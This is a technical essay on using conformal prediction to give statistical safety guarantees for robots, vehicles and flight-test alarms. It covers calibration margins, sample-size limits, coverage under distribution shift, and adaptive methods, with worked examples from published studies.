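1. Engineers record how pedestrians move in many scenes. They train the network on some of the recordings and keep others as calibration data.
2. They run the network on each calibration scene and measure how far each pedestrian ended up from the predicted position. The largest of these distances is the scene's score. They calculate separate scores for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on.
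3. They sort the scores and choose one near the top as the margin.
4. While the robot moves, software draws a circle with that radius around each predicted position.
5. The planner finds a route that stays outside every circle by a chosen safety distance. The robot carries out only the first step of the route, then observes the pedestrians again and makes a new plan.

Suppose the margin is 0.8 metres and the safety distance is 0.5 metres. The route must then stay at least 1.3 metres from each predicted position. If a prediction is wrong by 0.8 metres or less, the person is still at least 0.5 metres from the robot. The robot can come too close only when an error exceeds the margin.

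Predictions are less accurate further ahead, so the circles for later steps are larger. Frequent replanning reduces this problem because the robot moves only one step before it gets new predictions. Lindemann and colleagues proved that the replanning robot is safe if the one-step circles contain the pedestrians and the planner finds a permitted route every time.

### Why the guarantee holds for any network

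Suppose engineers have n calibration scores and allow an error rate of a. The margin is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 scores and an allowed error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration scenes and the new scene would not change their joint probability. When the new scene's score is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores, it is therefore equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. If it is in one of the first 90, at most 89 calibration scores are smaller, so it cannot exceed the 90th smallest calibration score. It does exceed that score in any of the last ten places, so the new error is within the margin with probability 90/100.

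For other values of n and a, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − a because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − a). Tied scores can only increase the probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − a by at most 1/(n + 1), so coverage is only slightly higher than the engineers asked for.

In this argument, the network is only a fixed rule that gives each scene a score. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so the number of layers, the weights and the reasons for a prediction don't matter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A rule that always predicts that pedestrians will stand still would have the same 90% coverage as a good network, but its circles would be much larger, and the robot might find no way through. A better network therefore makes the robot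 more useful without changing the guarantee. However, the engineers must not train the network on the calibration scenes, because its errors there would probably be smaller than on new scenes.

The pedestrians must stay within the circles at every step of the route. Lindemann and colleagues used Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the chances of each failure. To keep the chance that a pedestrian leaves a circle during a 20-step run to at most 5%, they allowed a chance of 5% / 20 = 0.25% at each step.

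### Results in two simulators

In the first simulation, a robot had to get past three pedestrians in 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. The team used 2,000 artificial scenes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. With an error rate of 0.25% allowed per step, k is ⌈2,001 × 0.9975⌉ = 1,996, so each margin was the fifth-largest of the 2,000 calibration errors. Every pedestrian stayed within the predicted circles at all 20 steps in 498 of the 500 test scenes, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

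Large errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same scenes, but Boole's inequality adds their probabilities as if the errors never coincided. The circles are therefore larger than they need to be, and the robot takes longer detours. Replanning partly offsets this. The team's penalty for high speeds and long routes averaged 367 with replanning and 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end.

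The second simulation used CARLA, a driving simulator. A car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians, and it planned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking five seconds ahead. It violated the safety distance once in 100 test runs. Lindemann and colleagues say this confirms their theorem, which they had set to allow five violations in 100 runs.

However, the team had changed the method in ways that the theorem does not cover. Because it had little calibration data, the team divided the 5% failure allowance by 30, although a run had 60 planning steps, so the total allowance over a run was 10%. For each number of steps ahead, the team also used the smallest margin from any point in the run, whereas the proof uses the margin for the current moment. And because the planner's simple model of the car did not match the simulator, the team let the planner break the distance rule at a penalty.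 The result is therefore better treated as an ordinary test, in which one violation in 100 runs supports a violation rate below about 4.7%, at 95% confidence.

### How much calibration data a rare failure needs

The formula works only if k is no greater than n, since nobody can pick the 20th smallest of 18 scores. This requires

n ≥ 1/a − 1

Engineers need at least 19 calibration examples for an error rate of 5%. With fewer, only an infinite margin keeps the guarantee, and the robot could not move. If they divide the 5% evenly over 20 steps, they need at least 399 examples. For an error rate of one in a billion, they need at least 999,999,999.

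With only these minimum numbers of examples, the margin equals the largest error in the data, so one faulty recording could make every circle several metres wide. The examples must also come from separate scenes, because 20 successive positions of one pedestrian are closer to one example than to 20.

If engineers score each scene by its largest error at any step, they don't have to divide the error rate among the steps. Nineteen scenes are then enough for a 5% error rate over the whole run. But the same margin applies to every step, so the circles for the next moment become as large as those for several seconds ahead, unless the engineers rescale the errors first.

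A low error rate per run can still mean several errors an hour. Suppose a robot works in ten-second episodes and a pedestrian leaves the predicted circles in 1% of them. An hour has 360 episodes, so there would be 3.6 such misses an hour on average. A miss doesn't always lead to a collision, because the person may walk away from the robot, and the robot replans a moment later. But the conformal guarantee doesn't give the share of misses that end in contact. If one miss in 1,000 did, the robot would touch someone about once every 280 hours.

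Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. To guarantee that a conformal predictor misses no more often than that, engineers would need about 360 billion separate ten-second recordings, or a billion hours of data. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't avoid the limits of testing.

### What an average of 95% can hide

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single calibration set. With 99 scores and an allowed error rate of 10%, the coverage averages 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give less than 85%. With 999 scores, the standard deviation is about one point.

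The minimum sample sizes therefore give weaker assurance than they appear to. If engineers use 19 scores for an error rate of 5%, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 95%, they need 59 scores, even if they use the largest as the margin. The 3/T rule for failure-free testing gives almost the same number.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, so coverage can be much lower in some of them, as with the taxiway wrapper in fog. Suppose 1% of the people a robot meets use wheelchairs, and the network learned mostly from people walking. If the circles contain 96% of everyone else, they can miss every wheelchair user and still have 95% coverage overall. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, make the same point with the example of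 a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but never for those under 25.

Having 95% coverage in every individual situation would be better, but this is impossible in any useful form without further assumptions. A situation means one exact set of past positions and speeds, which will almost certainly never occur in the data. If engineers assume nothing about how behaviour varies between similar situations, they can't rule out that people behave quite differently in this one. Barber and colleagues restate the theorem that, when the inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must give regions of infinite average size in almost every situation. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the result to Vovk, Lei and Wasserman.

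Engineers can achieve a weaker aim, 95% coverage for every group above a certain size, by raising the overall coverage. If the circles miss 0.5% of all people, and all of those misses fall on a group that makes up 10% of the population, that group has a miss rate of 5%. An overall coverage of 99.5% therefore protects every group of at least 10%, including groups nobody has thought of. Protecting groups as small as 1% requires an overall coverage of 99.95%, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration scenes, or 39,999 if engineers also divide the error rate over 20 steps. The circles become very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without additional assumptions.

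If engineers can name the group, they can use Mondrian conformal prediction, a less demanding method that calibrates each group separately. With 399 recordings of wheelchair users, they could compute a margin for that group alone, even with the error rate divided over 20 steps. The robot would then have to recognise wheelchairs, probably with another learned predictor, or use the larger of the two margins for everybody. Wheelchair users hired for the recordings might also move differently from people who aren't being filmed. Explanations of the network might suggest other groups that need their own margin, just as they can suggest tests.

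Other partial remedies adjust the margin to the scene. Engineers can divide each error by an estimate of the scene's difficulty, so that the circles grow in difficult scenes and shrink in easy ones. They can also give more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several lines of research on such relaxed guarantees, none of which gives exact coverage in every situation.

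### A wrapper around detected objects

The simulated pedestrians' positions were known, but a real robot gets positions from a detector, and engineers can put a conformal wrapper around that too. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) did this for a detector that draws boxes around railway signals, using 3,414 images from videos of 41 French lines. In the simplest version, the score is the furthest the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side, and the wrapper moves all four sides of the predicted box outwards by the margin.

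The team tried three kinds of guarantee, each at the 90% level. The table shows how many times longer the sides of the boxes became on average. "Fine-tuned" means the team trained the detector further on railway images.

| Detector | 90% of detected signals lie inside their boxes | In 90% of images, at least three-quarters of all signals lie inside boxes | On average, 90% of the signals' area lies inside boxes |
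|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.35 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DETR | 1.81 | Impossible | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet | 1.53 | 9.83 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 25.96 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 1.61 | 7.74 | 2.16 |

The first guarantee covers only the signals that a detector finds, so a detector that finds only the easy ones can have small margins and high coverage. The fine-tuned YOLOv5m looks best by this guarantee, but it detected few signals. Its boxes grow by only a third, and they contained 94% of the signals it detected in the test images.

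The other guarantees count missed signals, which changes the ranking of the detectors. If a detector finds nothing in an image, the wrapper has no box to enlarge. Two of the detectors found nothing so often that no margin could give the required coverage. The fine-tuned YOLOv5m could meet the stricter guarantee only with boxes 26 times as long, large enough to include signals it had missed. Andéol and colleagues call this method's boxes unusable in practice. The area guarantee was much easier for DiffusionDet to meet, but it permits boxes that cut off part of a signal.

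A motion planner has the same weakness. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no predicted position to draw a circle around, and a guarantee about prediction accuracy does not cover that person.

### A wrapper around a model of the vehicle

Planners also need a model of how the vehicle will respond to a command. Hsu and Tsukamoto learned this model from data in four simulated systems and put a conformal margin around it. They scored each run by the model's largest error at any time step, so they did not need to divide the allowed error rate among the steps.

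In one example, a car follows another and must keep a gap at least as long as the distance it covers in one second. Call any additional gap the spare distance, s. An ordinary controller lets the spare distance shrink, according to the learned model, by at most 2s per second, so that it never reaches zero. But the model may be wrong. The conformal margin for its error was 0.102 at 95% coverage. Because an error can affect both the gap and the car's speed, the effect on s can be up to √2 × 0.102, or 0.144 metres per second. The new rule is therefore

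predicted change in s ≥ −2s + 0.144

When the spare distance is 1 metre, the controller may let it shrink at about 1.86 metres per second instead of 2. When it is zero, the model must predict that it will grow at 0.144 metres per second or more.

The team simulated runs of five seconds from 30 starting points. The car always kept the required gap with the margin, but the gap became too short without it. The margin made a similar difference in the other three examples, which were balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and steering a car around an obstacle. All the data were free of measurement noise. The learned models were mostly sums of simple terms that a person could read, but the method would work equally for a neural network.

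The proof requires the model's errors in a new run to be exchangeable with those in the calibration runs. This may not hold, because engineers use the margin to design the controller, and the new controller may take the vehicle into situations that were rare in the calibration runs. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume that this does not affect the errors.

### When a larger margin makes a car less safe

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) reports signs of this problem in a simulated car that has to overtake another while a third comes towards it. A simple controller that ignored the other vehicles crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. The researchers added a learned safety filter, which estimates how safe the car's next position would be and takes over if that estimate minus a conformal margin is zero or less.

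They trained five versions of the filter from different random starts. The share of runs with violations ranged from 2% to 22%, and the filter with the largest margin had the most. The team thinks a large margin probably makes the filter take over early, in situations that were rare in training, where its actions can be dangerous. A combination of all five filters had violations in 4% of runs. With 50 runs, that is only one more than the best single filter, while the worst filter had ten more than the best.

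Tabbara and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they run the finished system from new random starting points and treat each complete run as one example. The data then already include any situation that the margin itself causes. If k of N runs fail, the next run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). Two failures in 50 runs would give a lower bound of 48/51, or about 94%.

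*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a neural network that steers a simulated car between obstacles to a target. A run scores zero if the car stays inside a series of safe boxes and reaches the target, and more than zero otherwise. All 1,000 simulated runs from each of three starting areas scored zero. For an error rate of 0.1%, the bound on the next run's score is the kth smallest score, where k = ⌈1,001 × 0.999⌉ = 1,000. That score is zero, so the next run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%.

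Conformal prediction serves here as a test, since no component receives an enlarged region. By the 3/T rule, 1,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The 0.1% figure is also correct, but it is an average over all the sets of 1,000 runs that the team might have drawn, while the 0.3% allows for the chance that this particular set was lucky. An authority that has to judge one set of runs would probably prefer the 0.3%. Both figures apply only to the simulator's starting points and disturbances, which the team drew at random from fixed ranges.

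### A safety case for a delivery robot

With a conformal wrapper, a company can support a numerical claim about a system that contains an opaque network, such as that its pavement robot keeps half a metre away from pedestrians in at least 95% of its trips. An assessor can check the recordings, the sorting of the errors and the planner's distance rule, all of which involve data or ordinary code. If the circles vary with the difficulty of the scene, their size might also serve as the indication of confidence that EASA's EXP-04 calls for.

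The company would first have to argue that the calibration scenes represent the robot's actual trips. Recordings from summer afternoons in one city are weak evidence about icy mornings in another. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot does not change how pedestrians move, which is doubtful if people step aside for it or children run up to it. Proposed remedies for changing conditions include the continually adjusted margins in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022).

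The sensors need separate safety evidence because the planner can avoid only the people they detect. The brakes and steering need it too, because the proof assumes that the robot moves as planned.

The company must also decide what the robot should do when no permitted route exists. On a crowded pavement, the circles may cover all the free space. If the planner then has to break its distance rule, the guarantee no longer applies. Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback on a pavement, but it can be dangerous halfway across a road. A smaller margin would let the robot keep moving but would allow more misses.

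Finally, 95% may not be good enough. If the robot makes 100 trips a day, the claim permits five violations a day. The company could add an independent guard, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within half a metre. The company would then have to measure how well the scanner works in situations where the predictions fail, such as a child suddenly running towards the robot.

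## A flight-test alarm and conformal guarantees under changed conditions

Conformal prediction can set the threshold of an alarm as well as the size of a margin. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm that tells a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. They calibrated it entirely on simulated flights, so its guarantee depends on how closely real flights resemble the simulated ones.

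### An alarm for test pilots

Test pilots fly manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft responds, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will do. The study used a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder in one direction and then the other, for a second each. The team counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The alarm had to sound at least a quarter of a second before the acceleration reached that limit.

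The alarm runs every 0.05 seconds and uses six measurements: the sideslip angle, the roll and yaw rates, the sideways acceleration, and the positions of the ailerons and rudder.

1. A linear formula takes the last three sets of measurements and predicts the six values a quarter of a second ahead.
2. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares this prediction with stored examples from simulated runs. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one.
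3. If the score is at or below a threshold, the alarm sounds.

To set the threshold, the team scored each of 50 simulated unsafe runs against the other stored examples. For a miss rate of at most 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, because 51 × 0.9 rounds up to 46. A new unsafe run that is exchangeable with the 50 then triggers the alarm in time with at least 90% probability. With 50 runs, the team could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%.

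The team built the alarm from ten different sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 simulated runs. The miss rate stayed below the chosen limit across the plotted range. The guarantee does not cover false alarms, so an alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it. In the team's plots, the alarm stayed silent in more safe runs than versions without the prediction step did. But a simpler rule, which only checks how close the predicted sideways acceleration is to the limit, did at least as well. Feldman and colleagues designed the classifier for limits that are harder to write down, such as stress on the aircraft's structure.

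### Whether a real flight resembles the simulated ones

The study used only simulated flights, generated with a linear model of aircraft motion from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school. The team drew the model's parameters at random from a known range, and the guarantee assumes the real aircraft is one more such draw. The guarantee could fail if the real parameters lie outside that range, if the aircraft doesn't respond linearly, or if gusts and imperfect rudder inputs change the motion.

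Even if the range is right, the 10% is a share of aircraft, not of flights. Each simulated aircraft performs the manoeuvre in only one way, so the alarm either always works for that aircraft or never does. A test pilot flying an aircraft it misses could get no warning on any attempt. Real flights vary a little, but the misses would still tend to occur on the same aircraft.

Real calibration data would be hard to get, because the method needs flights that became unsafe. Using the alarm adds to the problem, since when a pilot responds by abandoning a manoeuvre, nobody learns whether the aircraft would have exceeded the limit.

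### How a margin loses coverage

The delivery robot's margin has the same weakness. Suppose the errors of its pedestrian predictor are evenly spread between 0 and 1 metre in dry weather, so a margin of 0.9 metres covers 90% of them. On icy pavements, people slip and change direction, and the errors are evenly spread between 0 and 1.5 metres. The same margin now covers only 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The robot still draws circles of the same size, so its display doesn't show that 40% of people now move outside them.

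Readable models can lose coverage too. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) added noise to the inputs of a rule-based classifier. With an ordinary conformal wrapper, coverage fell from about 90% to 55%, while the wrapper still gave barely more than one possible answer per case. A wrapper that used the rules' measure of plausibility kept 77% coverage, but its average number of answers per case rose from 1.35 to 4.10.

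Natural changes can be worse. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney disease risk models on a new patient population and found coverage of 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%.

### Reweighting the data or widening the margin

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can give some calibration examples more weight. Suppose 90% of the robot's calibration scenes are dry and 10% icy, but half of its trips will be on ice. Each icy scene should then count nine times as much as a dry one. The ordinary margin would be about 0.93 metres and cover only 78% of errors on these trips. The reweighted margin would be 1.2 metres and cover all errors in dry weather and 80% on ice, or 90% overall.

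*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) sets out the assumptions of this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues developed. The relation between the inputs and the true outcome must stay the same, and engineers must know, or estimate very accurately, how much more common each kind of input has become. In the example, the weather must be one of the inputs, and people must move on ice as they did in the icy recordings. If there are no icy recordings, weighting cannot make up for the missing data. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, so 100 scenes weighted in this way provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

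If engineers can only put an upper bound on the change, they can widen the margin instead. For example, if they can justify the claim that no event's probability will change by more than five percentage points, a margin that covers 95% of the calibration errors will cover at least 90% of errors in operation. Cauchois and colleagues developed a general version of this method for several measures of change.

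The limit is hard to justify. Moving from dry pavements to ice is a change of 33 points, because the chance of an error above 1 metre rises from zero to one in three. To guarantee 90% coverage after such a change, engineers would need 123% coverage beforehand, so only an infinite margin would work. If they assume a smaller change to get a usable margin, the guarantee is valid only if the change is really that small.

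### Adjusting the margin after every prediction

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method that doesn't require engineers to know anything about the change in advance. Adaptive conformal inference keeps a working error rate, a, and updates it after each prediction:

next a = a + γ × (target − miss)

The term miss is 1 if the true value was outside the region and 0 if it was inside, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. A smaller a gives a larger margin. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a true value inside the region raises a by 0.005, and one outside lowers it by 0.045.

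The table shows the robot on ice. The robot still uses the calibration errors from dry conditions, so the margin is 1 − a metres when a is between 0 and 1.

| Step | Working error rate a | Margin (m) | Actual error (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.4 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.2 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.940 | 0.7 | Hit |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.935 | 1.1 | Miss |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1.3 | Miss |
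| 6 | −0.025 | Infinite | 0.8 | Hit |

After the third miss, *a* is negative and the margin becomes infinite. The robot then has no permitted route for five steps, until automatic hits bring *a* back to zero. Engineers would normally also add the new errors to the calibration data, so that the margin could grow beyond 1 metre without becoming infinite.

This mechanism also explains the guarantee. When a is negative, no further misses can occur, so a can never fall much below zero. A similar argument stops it from rising much above one. The share of misses must therefore approach the target, whatever happens to the data. After T predictions in this example, the share is within 19/T of the 10% target, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 in their experiments, which gives steadier margins but loosens the limit to 181/T, or about 18 percentage points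 after 1,000 predictions.

The average miss rate can be on target even when the misses come in a dangerous run. Suppose the robot spends 100 steps on a quiet street where every prediction is accurate. The working error rate climbs to 0.6 and the margin shrinks to 0.4 metres. Then a school lets out and every error exceeds 1 metre. The robot can miss 14 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite, which takes seven seconds at two predictions a second. If 26 hits follow, the robot has missed 14 of 140 predictions, exactly the 10% target. A larger γ would shorten the run of misses but make the margin fluctuate more.

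*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. Gibbs and Candès derived limits for shorter periods in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), but these can be turned into statements about coverage only if the errors are distributed smoothly enough.

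The method also requires the true value soon after each prediction. A robot that predicts where a pedestrian will go can observe the actual path a moment later, but a camera-based landing aid may not have the true value in flight.

Restored coverage may also be of little practical use. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to three business classification tasks whose coverage had collapsed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage rose by 48 to 72 percentage points, but in one task the prediction sets grew to include at least 74% of the 459 possible answers, which for a robot would be equivalent to circles that fill the pavement.

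### Weighing misses by their consequences

The update rule treats a near miss and a serious collision alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replaced the miss in the rule with

loss = miss × (1 + w × cost)

where the cost runs from 0, if the system stayed within its safety limits, to 1 for the worst violation, and w sets how much severity matters. With w = 10 and the same target and γ as before, a harmless miss still lowers the working error rate by 0.045. A miss with a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.295, so the margin grows much faster.

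Wu and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the share of steps with violations is at most the target and the average cost is at most the target divided by w. The proof assumes the controller can always find an action that respects the margin. To meet this assumption, they suggest a fallback such as emergency braking.

They tested the method on four simulated systems with 10,000 steps per run. The table gives results for one of them, MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill.

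| Method | Target | Steps with violations | Average cost | Task score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10% | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 10% | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 1% | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 1% | 0.30% | 0.0001 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware method had far fewer violations and performed slightly worse at its task. But the standard method with a 1% target did better on all three measures than the cost-aware method with a 10% target. On this task, much of the advantage may therefore come from greater overall caution, which engineers could also get by choosing a stricter target. The clearest sign that weighing severity helps comes from another system, whose dynamics changed during the run. There, the cost-aware controller recovered after one violation, while the standard one had ten in the same period.

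Both methods react only after something has gone wrong. With a 10% target and w = 10, the long-run guarantee permits about 90 violations of the worst kind in 10,000 steps. That rate may be tolerable if the worst violation is a scratched parcel, but not if it is an injured pedestrian.

### When a new plan changes how people move

A robot can also change the conditions itself. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians behave around a slow car, compute a margin, and find that it permits a faster route. Pedestrians may react differently to the faster car, so the recordings may no longer represent their behavior. New recordings would give a new margin, which would lead to another route.

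Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by changing the plan gradually. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, run the resulting plan many times, and measure the prediction errors. Before they adopt a new plan, they add an allowance for how much it could change people's movements:

new margin = measured margin + κ × change in margin

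The constant κ combines two limits: how much the plan can change when the margin changes, and how much people's paths can change when the plan changes. Suppose the old margin is 2 metres, the measured errors would justify 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.5. The new margin is then 1.2 metres, which is the 0.8 metres justified by the errors plus 0.4 metres, or κ times the 0.8-metre reduction from the old margin. The team then runs the new plan, measures again, and usually reduces the margin further.

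If the limits are correct, the plan is safe in every round with a probability that the team set at 90%. That guarantee holds with 95% confidence, given the runs they collected. They also proved that the margin converges if κ is below one third.

In the first experiment, a simulated car met a pedestrian who moved away from it, and the predictor didn't account for this reaction. The team ran each plan 1,000 times. The margin settled at about 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above 90%. When the team recalibrated without the allowance, coverage dropped almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan stopped changing much. Coverage was also near zero with a fixed margin from recordings of a pedestrian who didn't react to the car. Because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, they can leave the predicted circle without being hit.

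In the second experiment, a simulated drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds, and it had no collisions. The methods without the allowance had none either, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The team used a κ of 0.6 here, so the proof that the margin settles does not apply, although it did settle.

The hardest assumption to justify is the limit on how much people respond to a change in the plan. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at 30 kilometres per hour and step out in front of one at 29, so a tiny change in the plan can move the person by several metres. Engineers would need a very large κ to cover this case, but the formula requires κ to be below 1 whenever the margin has to grow. They also need a starting plan that is already safe, and hundreds of runs before each change.

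### Limiting the departure from a safe controller

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much the controller's own actions change instead of modelling how others react. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Their method starts with a safe policy, one whose risk is already acceptable, and moves towards a new, better-performing policy as far as the evidence from the safe one allows. It caps each action's probability under the new policy at a set multiple of its probability under the safe one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

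Suppose a vehicle chooses among three speeds, and the cap is 2.

| Speed | Safe policy | New policy | After capping | After rescaling | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Fast | 5% | 70% | 10% | 25% | 20% |

The new policy would cause violations in 14.7% of cases, and the capped one in 6.75%. The engineers don't know the chances in the last column, but they can estimate the total from the safe policy's records. For example, a record of a fast trip counts five times because the capped policy chooses that speed five times as often as the safe policy does. The method starts with a small cap and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next, unknown case, would exceed the engineers' limit.

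The proof guarantees that the average loss is at most this limit plus a term that depends on how much replacing one calibration example would change the chosen cap. The exact weights it uses take too long to compute when the policy has changed several times, so the team approximated them.

None of the experiments controlled a physical system. In one, a model chose which data to learn from, and the method kept rule violations at the 20% limit on three datasets, one of which describes the movements of a robot arm. In another experiment, a language model proposed sequences resembling biological molecules. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Moderate limits reduced that share and slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

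The main obstacle to using the method on a vehicle is its assumption that the situations the vehicle meets stay the same when its policy changes. A faster car reaches the next crossing at a different moment and meets pedestrians who have already reacted to it. The method also requires the probability of each action, but many controllers always choose the same action in the same situation. If the car never drove fast under the safe policy, the records contain no evidence about driving fast.

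### Whether knowing what a model relies on can help

All these remedies require engineers to know something about which changes matter, or to discover it through misses. Interpretability might supply some of that knowledge, because a conformal guarantee requires only the predictor's errors to be exchangeable, so scenes can change in ways that don't affect those errors. For example, if pedestrians start wearing brighter coats, coverage is unaffected as long as the errors don't depend on coat colour. Evidence that the network ignores colour would support the assumption that they don't.

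Looking inside the network would not be enough by itself. The robot's predictor might use only people's past positions and ignore the weather, yet still make larger errors on ice because people move differently there. Inspection can show which inputs affect the predictions, but engineers need knowledge of the world to judge whether the actual outcome will still depend on those inputs in the same way.

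Lee tested whether knowing what a model relies on helps predict lost coverage. The models were gradient-boosted classifiers, which add up many small decision trees, and eight of the tasks used business records. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the following months, and tested them on data from after July. Coverage on the eight tasks fell by 0.1 to 77 percentage points, even though the data for all of them spanned the start of the same pandemic.

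Before looking at the test data, Lee computed the share of each model's total reliance on its inputs that fell on a single input. Across 16 tasks, including eight from other fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage (1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order). Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight business tasks, but their results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage.

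An engineer could also have found a more specific warning sign in the models. In two of the tasks with the worst losses, the most important input was a sales document number, and hardly any of the numbers in the training data appeared again later.

But the evidence is limited. Four of the 16 datasets had no real shift, so their coverage would probably have held whatever the models relied on. Including them may have strengthened the correlation. For neural networks, the correlation on the eight business tasks was 0.43, too weak to distinguish from chance. Lee suggests that networks can lose coverage by being sensitive to many inputs at once. For a camera network, engineers would also have to measure reliance on something like runway markings rather than single pixels.

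Robot researchers already combine internal activations with conformal thresholds, though mainly to detect failures. *SAFE* calibrates its alarm on familiar tasks and then uses it on new ones. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared several such alarms. On tasks missing from its training data, SAFE's simpler version scored a failed run above a successful one about 90% of the time, down from 93% on familiar tasks. An alarm that only looked for unusual activations fell from 90% to 63%, so it matters which information an alarm takes from the network.

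These percentages don't show that the threshold still works. If every score rises by 0.2 on a new task, failed runs still score higher than successful ones, but many successful runs trigger the alarm. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE and studies this kind of alarm under changed conditions. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) examines whether the signals that predict failure can be split into readable features, which could help engineers see what an alarm depends on.

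Engineers could check one such dependence in the landing aid by putting a conformal wrapper around it and measuring coverage as well as error in the targeted test on runways without white blocks. If coverage held, they would have evidence that the missing blocks do not matter for the margin.
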